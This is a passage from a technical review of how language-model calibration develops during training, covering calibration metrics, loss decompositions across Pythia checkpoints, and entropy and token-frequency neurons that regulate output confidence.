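$$\text{Full-ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \bigl|\,h_m - s_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, $s_m$ is the sum of the probabilities in bin $m$, and $h_m$ is the number of times that a token with a probability in that bin came next. If the probabilities between 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 500 over a test set, tokens given those probabilities should come next about 500 times.

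Full-ECE depends less on the number of bins than the token-by-token version does. When Liu and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 500, the standard deviation of Full-ECE was about 8% of its mean, compared with more than 40% for the token-by-token version. They then used ten bins to measure Full-ECE at different stages of training in the language model Baichuan-2 7B, and found that it fell steadily.

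This decline could be consistent with the plateau on the Pile. Probabilities below the top one may keep improving after the top one has settled, or the two models may differ. The decline is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues use it to support their metric, arguing that a good metric should improve as a model becomes more capable. That argument assumes that calibration improves with capability, which is what needs testing.

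Full-ECE can also miss large errors in the probabilities of tokens below 0.1. At most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more at any position, so with ten bins nearly the whole vocabulary falls into the lowest one, where errors can cancel. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and their true frequencies are the other way round, the Full-ECE is zero. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability also scores zero, because its probabilities add up to one at each position and exactly one token comes next. The condition that Liu and colleagues call "full calibration" is much weaker than the condition on the entire probability vector defined earlier.

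The recalibration gain is a stricter test. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it in small models that predict text one byte at a time. Because a byte has only 256 possible values, a small neural network can learn corrections to the entire distribution. They trained models of six sizes at four training lengths and scored the corrections on about two million bytes of held-out text. The table gives the average gain for individual models, in thousandths of a bit per byte. Training length is in bytes of text per parameter, and the exact lengths vary with model size.

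| Parameters | 25–35 bytes | 50–71 bytes | 100–141 bytes | 200–283 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 million | 8.68 | 8.23 | 8.03 | 7.17 |
| 2.65 million | 4.34 | 3.47 | 4.15 | 4.38 |
| 6.29 million | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 21.2 million | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 50.3 million | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 170 million | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

In the smallest model, the gain falls steadily with training, but by only 17% as the amount of text grows eightfold. The other sizes show no consistent trend. All the gains are below 1% of the reducible loss.

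Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also fitted a single temperature to the pooled predictions of several models. For the smallest size and shortest training, the temperature gained only 0.15 thousandths of a bit, while the neural network gained 9.05 thousandths. Most of the detectable error was therefore in the detailed shape of the distribution, and very little was general over- or underconfidence. We would expect this from the loss argument, since temperature is one of the easiest things for training to correct.

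These measurements are stronger evidence of early calibration than ECE is, because they cover every possible next byte. They don't cover the very beginning of training, since even the shortest run of the smallest model trained on about 28 million bytes. These byte-level models are also smaller than most of the Pythia models.

### Splitting the loss by rank

A different approach is to divide the loss into parts and follow each part through training. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, base their division on the rank of the correct token. Let $a_r$ be the fraction of positions where the correct token has rank $r$ in the model's predictions. Let $Q_r$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct token at those positions, and let $C$ be the sum of all the $Q_r$. The loss is then exactly

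$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_r a_r \ln a_r}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_r a_r \ln \frac{a_r}{Q_r / C}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Error-entropy is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which is the top rank in a good model. Self-alignment is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often each rank is correct and how much probability the model gives to correct tokens at that rank. The confidence term, $\ln C$, is subtracted in the loss, so raising it lowers the loss.

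Despite its name, the confidence term does not measure confidence as defined earlier, and it doesn't reliably detect overconfidence. For example, the earlier model predicts 0.95 where the true probability is 0.8. The correct token ranks first 80% of the time, so error-entropy is 0.500 nats. Self-alignment is 0.140 nats, which is the model's entire calibration error, and the confidence term is zero even though the model is overconfident.

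The confidence term can also be positive in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a calibrated model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at half of all positions and 0.6 and 0.4 at the other half. Error-entropy is then 0.562 nats, self-alignment 0.003 and the confidence term 0.066, for a total loss of 0.499. The term is positive because the model distinguishes easy positions from hard ones. In any fully calibrated model, the confidence term minus self-alignment equals the information that the model's output provides about the rank of the correct token.

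Yan and colleagues computed the three parts for Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They used between 400,000 and 1.1 million tokens each from Wikipedia, the web and the code site GitHub. Error-entropy fell throughout training. Self-alignment fell and the confidence term rose mainly after most of the fall in error-entropy. The 12-billion-parameter model also improved on all three parts.

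In the 410-million-parameter model, the two distributions that self-alignment compares were clearly different early in training and almost identical by step 10,000, within the first 7% of training. This suggests that the model learned which tokens were likely before it learned how much probability to give them. Such a brief mismatch is compatible with the loss argument. Its correction could be the same change as the early fall in ECE on the Pile, but the checkpoints are too far apart to tell.

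Yan and colleagues argue that training reduces error-entropy first because it starts out as the largest term. This explanation is incomplete, since gradient training responds to how much a change in the weights would lower the loss, and a large term can be slow to reduce. The later rise they report in the confidence term could mean that the model became better at distinguishing easy positions from hard ones, with no change in calibration.

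They also compared 32 finished models and concluded that only error-entropy falls predictably with size. Within the Pythia family, however, a power law fitted the confidence term fairly well, explaining 70% to 84% of its variation on the three kinds of text.

### A run in which calibration got worse

Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, reports the opposite trend. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using five random seeds. In every run, confidence rose while calibration worsened. The average ECE increased from 0.0049 in the first half of training to 0.0058 in most of the second half, and from 0.033 to 0.040 on news articles, which the models had not trained on.

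These runs probably don't show how calibration develops from scratch. The average entropy over steps 50 to 1,500 was only 1.35 nats, far lower than a newly initialised model could plausibly reach so soon. Durai does not state the starting weights, but the low entropy suggests that he started from the released, pretrained GPT-2. WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so the runs may have repeated it several times. The loss argument predicts growing overconfidence when a model trains repeatedly on the same small text.

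The 0.0009 rise in ECE is too small to affect most uses of a model, and the final value is still very low. Durai reports that the increase is statistically significant, but his test compares checkpoints from the same runs, which are not independent. He also divides training into three phases with a procedure that always produces three, using preset boundaries if it finds no clear change. The phases are therefore convenient for describing the runs but are not evidence that calibration develops in distinct stages.

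### Checkpoints of newer models

Pythia had far less training text than is usual for current models, so we also need results from checkpoints of newer models. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. It uses Olmo 3 and Marin, two open model families with public pretraining checkpoints. It tests whole answers to factual questions, so it can't show whether next-token ECE levels off in the same way, but it does identify a problem that affects any comparison of checkpoints on a fixed set of questions.

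Wang and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's confidence as the probability of its most likely answer. On trivia questions at later checkpoints, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. When they replaced these confidences with an earlier checkpoint's confidences in its own answers, which contain no information about the later checkpoint, the figure was still 83%. Questions that are easy for one checkpoint tend to be easy for the next, so the earlier confidences still help predict which of the later checkpoint's answers are correct.

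To remove this advantage, they kept only questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered wrongly. The copied confidences then did no better than chance, at 50%, while the later checkpoints' own confidences reached 73%. Always choosing the later of the two checkpoints reached 63%. So the model's confidence changed with its knowledge, but much less closely than the results on all questions suggested.

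## Neurons that raise or lower a model's confidence

ECE and the recalibration gain measure only a model's output, so researchers have searched fully trained models for the parts that set confidence. They have found a small number of neurons, mostly in the last layer, that change how widely the model spreads probability across tokens while hardly changing which token is most likely. It is less clear whether these neurons improve calibration.

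GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, built from a stack of layers. At each position in a text, the network holds a hidden state, which is a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Each layer adds to the hidden state through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and through neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state, then adds a fixed vector, its output weights, multiplied by that activation. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state and the unembedding matrix turns the result into logits.

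### Large weights with little visible effect

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) traced how information moves through GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but passing those weights straight through the unembedding matrix gave unusually even token probabilities, so the neurons didn't seem to favour any prediction strongly. Katz and Belinkov suggested that these neurons add a nearly constant vector to the hidden state, and called them regularization neurons.

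Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) independently found the same kind of neuron, which they describe in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They looked at the neurons with the largest weights in one copy of GPT-2 Medium. The neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights was in the last layer and had a more uniform effect on the logits than any other neuron in the model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the neuron seemed to do almost nothing.

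This is puzzling because the model's developers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weights that don't help lower the loss should shrink towards zero, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful. But no layers follow the last one, so its neurons can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the logits.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed that the neuron works through the normalisation. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which, leaving aside its learned parameters, computes

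$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If a neuron adds a long vector to $x$, the denominator grows and everything else in the hidden state shrinks.

To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at different values and did the same with 20 ordinary neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of the large neuron greatly increased the denominator and the entropy, but barely changed the rank of the correct token. They called it an entropy neuron. In the previous layer, they found a neuron whose output weights pointed almost the opposite way, and raising its activation lowered the average entropy.

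These experiments show what the neurons can do when researchers set their activations by hand. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show the model using the neurons this way on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation even lowered the entropy.

### How a longer hidden state lowers confidence

Suppose a hidden state with a mean of zero produces the logits 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy is about 0.44 nats. A neuron then adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to the hidden state, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The hidden state becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so the normalisation divides its original part by an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

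The logits fall to 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.768, 0.187 and 0.045. The entropy rises to about 0.66 nats, while the ranking stays the same. The effect is the same as a temperature of $\sqrt{2}$. However, Guo and colleagues fitted a single temperature for all inputs, whereas a neuron's activation can differ at every position. The match with temperature is also slightly inexact in GPT-2, because LayerNorm adds a learned offset after the division, and this offset doesn't shrink.

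The same neuron can also raise confidence. If the hidden state already contains a component equal in length and opposite in direction to the neuron's vector, adding the vector cancels that component and shortens the hidden state, so the logits grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall, since the model has neurons that write in both directions.

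### Directions that barely reach the logits

The mechanism requires directions in the hidden state that have almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that such directions exist and that entropy neurons write to them. They first searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights and a low value of

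$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's output weights, $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. Each term is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $u_t$. A neuron that promotes years and little else has a high variance, because its cosine is large for a few hundred tokens and near zero for the rest. A neuron with a low variance has nearly the same cosine for every token. The formula ignores the size of the weights, so the search uses size as a separate criterion. Stolfo and colleagues selected six entropy neurons this way.

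They then applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This splits the space of hidden states into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix passes that direction on to the logits. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero near index 755, so about a dozen directions have hardly any influence on the logits, even though the model has only 768 directions for predicting 50,257 tokens. These dozen or so directions form the effective null space.

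To measure how much of a neuron's output lies in this space, Stolfo and colleagues computed

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top w\|}{\|w\|}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the directions with the smallest singular values, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. A random vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely to the null space. Even so, a high $\rho$ doesn't rule out a direct effect. At a $\rho$ of 0.95, the part of the vector outside the null space is still 31% as long as the whole, which can matter when the weights are large.

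The reason training leaves these directions unused for predicting tokens is unclear, but Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training and so encourages the network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest. They compared only one pair of models and examined the matrix, not the neurons, so dropout may encourage entropy neurons without being necessary for them.

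### Freezing the normalisation

The weights alone can't show how much a neuron acts through the normalisation on real text. Stolfo and colleagues measured this by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and observing what changes. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in the loss at each position. The average of these changes is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the replacement but kept the LayerNorm denominator at its original value. The change that remained is the direct effect, and the share that depends on the normalisation is

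$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

For example, if the total effect is 0.010 nats and the direct effect is 0.002 nats, the normalisation accounts for 80%.

The test used 25,600 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, and compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones. Freezing the denominator made no significant difference for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. This is much stronger evidence than setting activations by hand, because it uses the activations that occur on ordinary text.

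Replacing an activation with its average keeps the constant part of the neuron's contribution, so the test measures only how the neuron's influence varies from one position to another. This variation is more interesting than the constant part, because the model could produce a constant temperature more simply by scaling its unembedding matrix. The total effect averages absolute changes in loss, so a large value doesn't imply that the neuron helps the model. For example, a neuron that raises the loss by 0.1 nats on nine tokens and lowers it by 0.9 nats on a tenth has a total effect of 0.18 nats but doesn't change the average loss.

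Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where even the clearest entropy neurons act mostly by changing the logits directly. The weaker result in Pythia is inconvenient because its checkpoints are among the best available for studying when such neurons form. The reason for the variation is unknown, though Stolfo and colleagues suggest differences in architecture and training settings.

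### Token frequency neurons

A model that has little information about the next token can predict something close to the unigram distribution, which is the frequency of each token in the training data. Stolfo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of Pythia 410M's output, the closer that output usually is to the token frequencies in the Pile, its training data. They therefore looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from those frequencies.

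If $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, the relevant direction in the logits is

$$v_i = \ln f_i - \text{mean}(\ln f)$$

Adding $c$ times this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_i^{\,c}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This shifts probability toward common tokens when $c$ is positive and toward rare ones when it is negative.

The ablation works much as it does for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, then restored the part of the logits that lies along $v$. If restoring that part removed much of the ablation's effect, the neuron had been acting through token frequency. They found token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In the Pythia models, ablating these neurons changed the distance between the output and the unigram distribution about as much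 as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on this distance than the token frequency neurons did.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M (neuron 23.417) moves the output towards the unigram distribution and raises its entropy. Its weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect from this effect.

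A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Setting $c = -1$ divides each probability by the token's frequency, which gives 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19 after rescaling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the frequencies to the output drops from 0.092 to 0.005 nats, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats. Lowering the most common token's probability brings the output closer to the frequencies because the model had assigned that token 0.7, well above its frequency of 0.5.

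Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model on average favours common tokens more than their frequencies justify. If the final output had this bias over all text, training should already have corrected such a simple miscalibration.

The result for neuron 23.417 could also arise without such a bias. A small negative $c$ reduces the divergence at any position where the tokens the model expects are more common, by average log frequency, than tokens in general. In a calibrated model, this is true at some positions but not others, because the two averages match over the whole text. The result covers positions where the model's top token was correct, which probably include many easy, common words such as "of" and "the". The neuron may therefore be suppressing common tokens where the model strongly expects one.

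### Confidence on repeated text

When a passage repeats, a model can often predict the next token with high confidence by copying from the first occurrence. Transformers do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues studied what entropy neurons do in this situation by running GPT-2 Small on many 200-token sequences, each made of 100 tokens from C4 repeated once.

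Loss and entropy both dropped sharply in the second copy, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Stolfo and colleagues then clipped each neuron during the second copy, lowering its activation to its average from the first copy whenever it was higher. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming more confident. Clipping two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy.

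They also tested whether the induction heads cause the neuron's response. To disable a head, they forced all its attention onto the first token of the sequence, where many heads attend when inactive. Disabling the strongest induction head reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Also disabling two more brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

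The neuron seems to respond more to repetition than to which token is being copied. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, which removes most information about specific tokens, the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. The induction heads also appear to affect the neuron mostly through other components. Later layers made the largest direct contributions to the neuron, and the induction heads' direct contributions were often negative.

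Exact duplication is an unusual test because copying always gives the right answer in the second copy. The ideal confidence there is close to one, so removing the neuron could improve calibration. In natural text, a repetition can end at any point. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 passages from C4 that contained a repeated run of six tokens. Clipping neuron 11.2378 still lowered the entropy, but by at most 20%. A different neuron, 11.2870, was highly active only during the first few repeated tokens, when the repetition is least certain to continue.

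Four of the six token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined in Pythia 410M also became more active in the second copy of a repeated passage. Clipping neuron 23.417 there raised the entropy, so the neuron was making the model more confident, whereas it made the model less confident in correct predictions on ordinary text. This fits the idea that it suppresses common tokens. Doing so lowers the model's confidence when the top token is common, but raises it when the top token is rare, as it often is when the model copies a passage, because the suppressed tokens are then its competitors.

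### From entropy to calibration

A neuron that changes entropy doesn't necessarily improve calibration. In the three-token example, the entropy neuron lowers the top probability from 0.867 to 0.768. This raises the loss by 0.12 nats when the top token is correct and lowers it by 0.46 nats when the second token is correct. If the third token never comes next, the neuron lowers the average loss only when the top token is correct less than about 79% of the time.

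Stolfo and colleagues measured how the loss on individual tokens of ordinary text changes when neuron 11.2378 is clipped. The neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and greatly reduces it where the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron is active there and reduces the loss. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging.

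But any flattening of the probabilities would produce this pattern, including one that made calibration worse. To improve calibration, the neurons would have to be most active where the model would otherwise be overconfident. Measuring the ECE or the recalibration gain with and without the neurons could test this. Fitting a new temperature after removing them could also show whether a single fixed temperature could replace them. Stolfo and colleagues relied on entropy and the distance from the unigram distribution, which they acknowledge are rough proxies for confidence.

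A neuron that lowers the average loss might not improve calibration. Suppose a model makes two-way choices in two equally common kinds of context, always with confidence 0.9, and is right 95% of the time in one kind and 85% in the other. It is calibrated, because it is right 90% of the time overall. If a neuron changes the confidence to 0.95 in the first kind and 0.85 in the second, the average loss falls from 0.325 to 0.311 nats, but the calibration error stays at zero. Entropy neurons could be valuable just for adjusting confidence to the context in this way.

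These neurons have kept large weights despite weight decay, which is still the best reason, though an indirect one, to think that they lower the loss. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments provide limited support, since forcing the activation upwards raised the loss in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on whether the model was already underconfident or overconfident.

Neurons other than entropy neurons may matter as much for calibration. Gurnee and colleagues also found many suppression neurons near the end of GPT-2 Medium and Pythia models. These lower the logits of a particular set of tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis, yet they are most active when a token from that set does come next. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many imperfect neurons raise or lower the logits of the same set, and that their combined estimate is better calibrated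 than any one of them. If this is right, much of a model's calibration could come from neurons that affect specific tokens, and the few entropy neurons would make only a general adjustment.

### Conflicts between context and memory

Entropy neurons may restrain copying, given their link with induction heads. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this by giving models false statements that contradicted what they had learned in training. A typical prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or with something else. The researchers replaced the activations of about ten entropy neurons per model with their averages and counted how often the source of the answer changed. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets containing the same number of neurons.

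The table shows the percentage of answers that changed source. The last two columns count only prompts that the model first answered with something else or from memory, and give the average for random neurons in parentheses.

| Model | All changes | Something else to context | Memory to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1 | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
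| Phi-1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In four of the five models, removing these neurons made the model switch from an answer found in neither its memory nor the context to the context's answer more often than removing random neurons did. But the effects are small, with at most 1% of all answers changing. The evidence that the neurons favour memory over context is weaker. In three models, removing them caused fewer switches from memory to context than removing random neurons did, and only Mistral 7B had a large increase. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, removing entropy neurons changed more answers in total than removing about 91% of the random sets did, compared with 98% or 99% in the other models.

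The experiment also reveals little about confidence, because the models always gave their most likely token, and dividing all logits by the same positive number can't change which token that is. The changed answers must therefore come from other effects of the neurons, such as their direct influence on the logits. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm offset could also contribute, but the normalisation in Llama models has no such offset. The experiment shows that entropy neurons can occasionally change an answer, but not that the model uses its confidence mechanism to resolve conflicts.

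In Llama 3 8B, the neurons with low logit variance and a high $\rho$ had smaller output weights than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped weight size as a criterion for identifying entropy neurons. If these neurons have the same function as those in GPT-2, the large weights that first drew attention to entropy neurons aren't essential to them. The argument from weight decay is also weak for this model, because weight decay penalizes small weights only slightly.

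### After post-training

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, often changes how confident the model is. If entropy neurons were the main control on confidence, post-training might alter them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each base and post-trained model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten of these with the lowest logit variance.

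The lists of entropy neurons in the base and post-trained models shared eight to ten neurons in each of five comparisons. For the shared neurons, a ratio based on weight size and logit variance differed between the models by less than 2% of its usual value. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

The results support the narrower conclusion that post-training barely changes what these neurons write to the hidden state. This is unsurprising because post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. But post-training could change when the neurons are active by altering the layers that feed into them, which a comparison of output weights wouldn't detect. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to record the neurons' activations in both models on the same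 text, then substitute the base model's values into the post-trained model and check whether its confidence returns to the base model's level.

Du and colleagues considered only neurons with large weights, but Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons most likely to be entropy neurons in the closely related Llama 3 8B have small weights. The ten neurons that Du and colleagues compared in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore not be the ones that most affect its confidence.

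## When the confidence neurons and the parts they need are formed

Nobody appears to have tracked entropy neurons or token frequency neurons from the start of pretraining. The evidence for both comes from finished models, so it doesn't show when either forms. Some researchers have tracked larger groups of neurons that may include them, and others have measured when parts that these neurons rely on develop.

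### What an untrained network lacks

Training has to create both kinds of neuron, because a randomly initialised network contains neither. The final normalisation exists from the start as part of the architecture. But entropy neurons usually have very large output weights, and they need directions in the hidden state that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. If the output weights in GPT-2 Small start as independent random numbers of the same typical size, the length of each neuron's output weight vector varies by only about 2.5% from neuron to neuron, so no neuron starts with unusually large output weights.

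The effective null space is missing too. A matrix of independent random numbers with 50,257 rows and 768 columns treats all directions nearly alike, and the ratio of its smallest singular value to its largest is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{50257}-\sqrt{768}}{\sqrt{50257}+\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.78$$

In the trained GPT-2 Small, about a dozen singular values are close to zero. Token frequency neurons also have to develop during training, since a random neuron's effect on the logits typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.004 with the token frequency direction.

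Histograms in *Basic facts about language models during training*, from the AI company Conjecture, are consistent with this account. In a 125-million-parameter model, the weights of the neuron layers began with a bell-shaped distribution, and outliers then developed slowly in its tails. The histograms don't show which neurons the outliers belong to, so we can't tell from them when the entropy neurons formed.

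### Neurons followed across checkpoints

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five independently trained copies of GPT-2 Small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (25%, 50% and 75% of training). They looked for universal neurons, which respond to the same text in separately trained models. The idea comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who list several roles that neurons play in every copy of a model, including changing the entropy.

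For each neuron in one copy, Nandan and colleagues found the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated with it most closely over five million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the second copy's neurons within each layer. A neuron counted as universal if the difference was above 0.5. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at the first checkpoint to 5.56% and then 5.71%, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 gave the same pattern. In the last two layers, more than 90% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

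Nandan and colleagues' data don't show that entropy neurons, which sit mostly in the last layer, are in place a quarter of the way through training. They didn't separate entropy neurons from the rest, and they compared activations, not output weights. A neuron could respond to the same text throughout training even if its output vector moved into the null space much later. The first checkpoint is also too late to show how any of these neurons formed, since most of the universal ones already existed by then.

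Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all for neurons in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed little, which would be surprising because those make up about 95% of a network's neurons. Neither result concerns calibration.

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) studied something closer to token frequency neurons. They looked for neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M with a strong influence on rare tokens. At a series of checkpoints, they measured each neuron's total effect on the loss, using the same kind of ablation as Stolfo and colleagues. They used 25,088 tokens of web text and kept only correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary.

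Early in training, neurons' influence fell with rank roughly as a power law, starting from the top neuron. Later, the most influential neurons had more influence than that power law predicts. This group grew from about the top four neurons at first to about the top twenty late in training. Liu, Wang and Li describe this as specialisation through distinct phase transitions, but they also report that the group forms gradually, and the sharpest break they identify is between neurons of different rank, not between two moments in training.

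These neurons needn't be token frequency neurons, which shift every token's logit according to its frequency. The selection would also pick up entropy neurons and neurons that promote a few particular rare words. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers on fully trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, found the raised group for rare tokens but not for common ones. Entropy neurons rescale the logits of every token, so this is weak evidence that most of the group are not entropy neurons. Settling the matter would require running Stolfo and colleagues' test for token frequency neurons at each checkpoint.

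The best template for such a study is research on a different kind of neuron. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied Wasserstein neurons, which give very different outputs for similar inputs and whose output distribution is far from bell-shaped. They picked the top 1% of such neurons in an early layer of each finished Pythia model and traced them back through the checkpoints. In most model sizes, the neurons became distinct within 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. Early on, their weights changed direction faster than the layer's average, and afterwards more slowly.

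Choosing the neurons at the end of training can show when they became distinct, but it misses any neuron that did the same job for a while and then stopped. Kong and colleagues also repeated their ablation at different checkpoints and found that it damaged grammar more as the neurons developed. This showed when the model began to depend on the neurons, not just when they began to look unusual.

### The unembedding matrix

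Both kinds of confidence neuron act on the output through the unembedding matrix, which changes most very early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks this matrix across 32 checkpoints in three Pythia models and in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with a different design and training recipe. The paper fits a single dictionary of directions, each of which can grow, shrink or rotate during training, and rebuilds every token's row at every checkpoint from a small number of them.

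They combined six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints into a score that is high only when several happen together. In Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaks between step 512 and about step 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether chance could explain the peak, they shifted the six measures in time relative to one another, which gave p-values of 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. The start and end of this period are approximate because Pythia has only one public checkpoint inside it, at step 1,000. In OLMo-2 7B, the score peaks 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but the p-value is 0.12, so this peak could be due to chance.

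The matrix also begins to encode information about token categories around this time. He and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could predict from a token's row whether the token belongs to a broad category, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia 160M, the median accuracy over 35 categories rose from 0.499 at the start of training to 0.874 at the end. All 35 had become detectable by step 1,000, and 33 had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000, so part of this organisation comes before the window.

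A change in a model's output can come from the hidden state $h$, from the token's row $w$, or from both:

$$\Delta(h \cdot w) = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

To separate these, He and colleagues compared what a classifier could detect in the hidden state with what the model predicted. By step 512 in Pythia 6.9B, a classifier could identify almost perfectly whether a sentence opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's predictions of "is" or "are" were still at chance.

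They also decoded hidden states from one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix of another. In Pythia 1B, using the matrix from step 1,000 lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. Some of the 1.50 nats may be calibration error, but we can't tell from this experiment how much, because the new matrix can also recover information from the hidden state that the old output had lost.

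This lag depends partly on the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, changing only that rate. The typical direction in the dictionary peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the overall learning rate rises, didn't move the peak.

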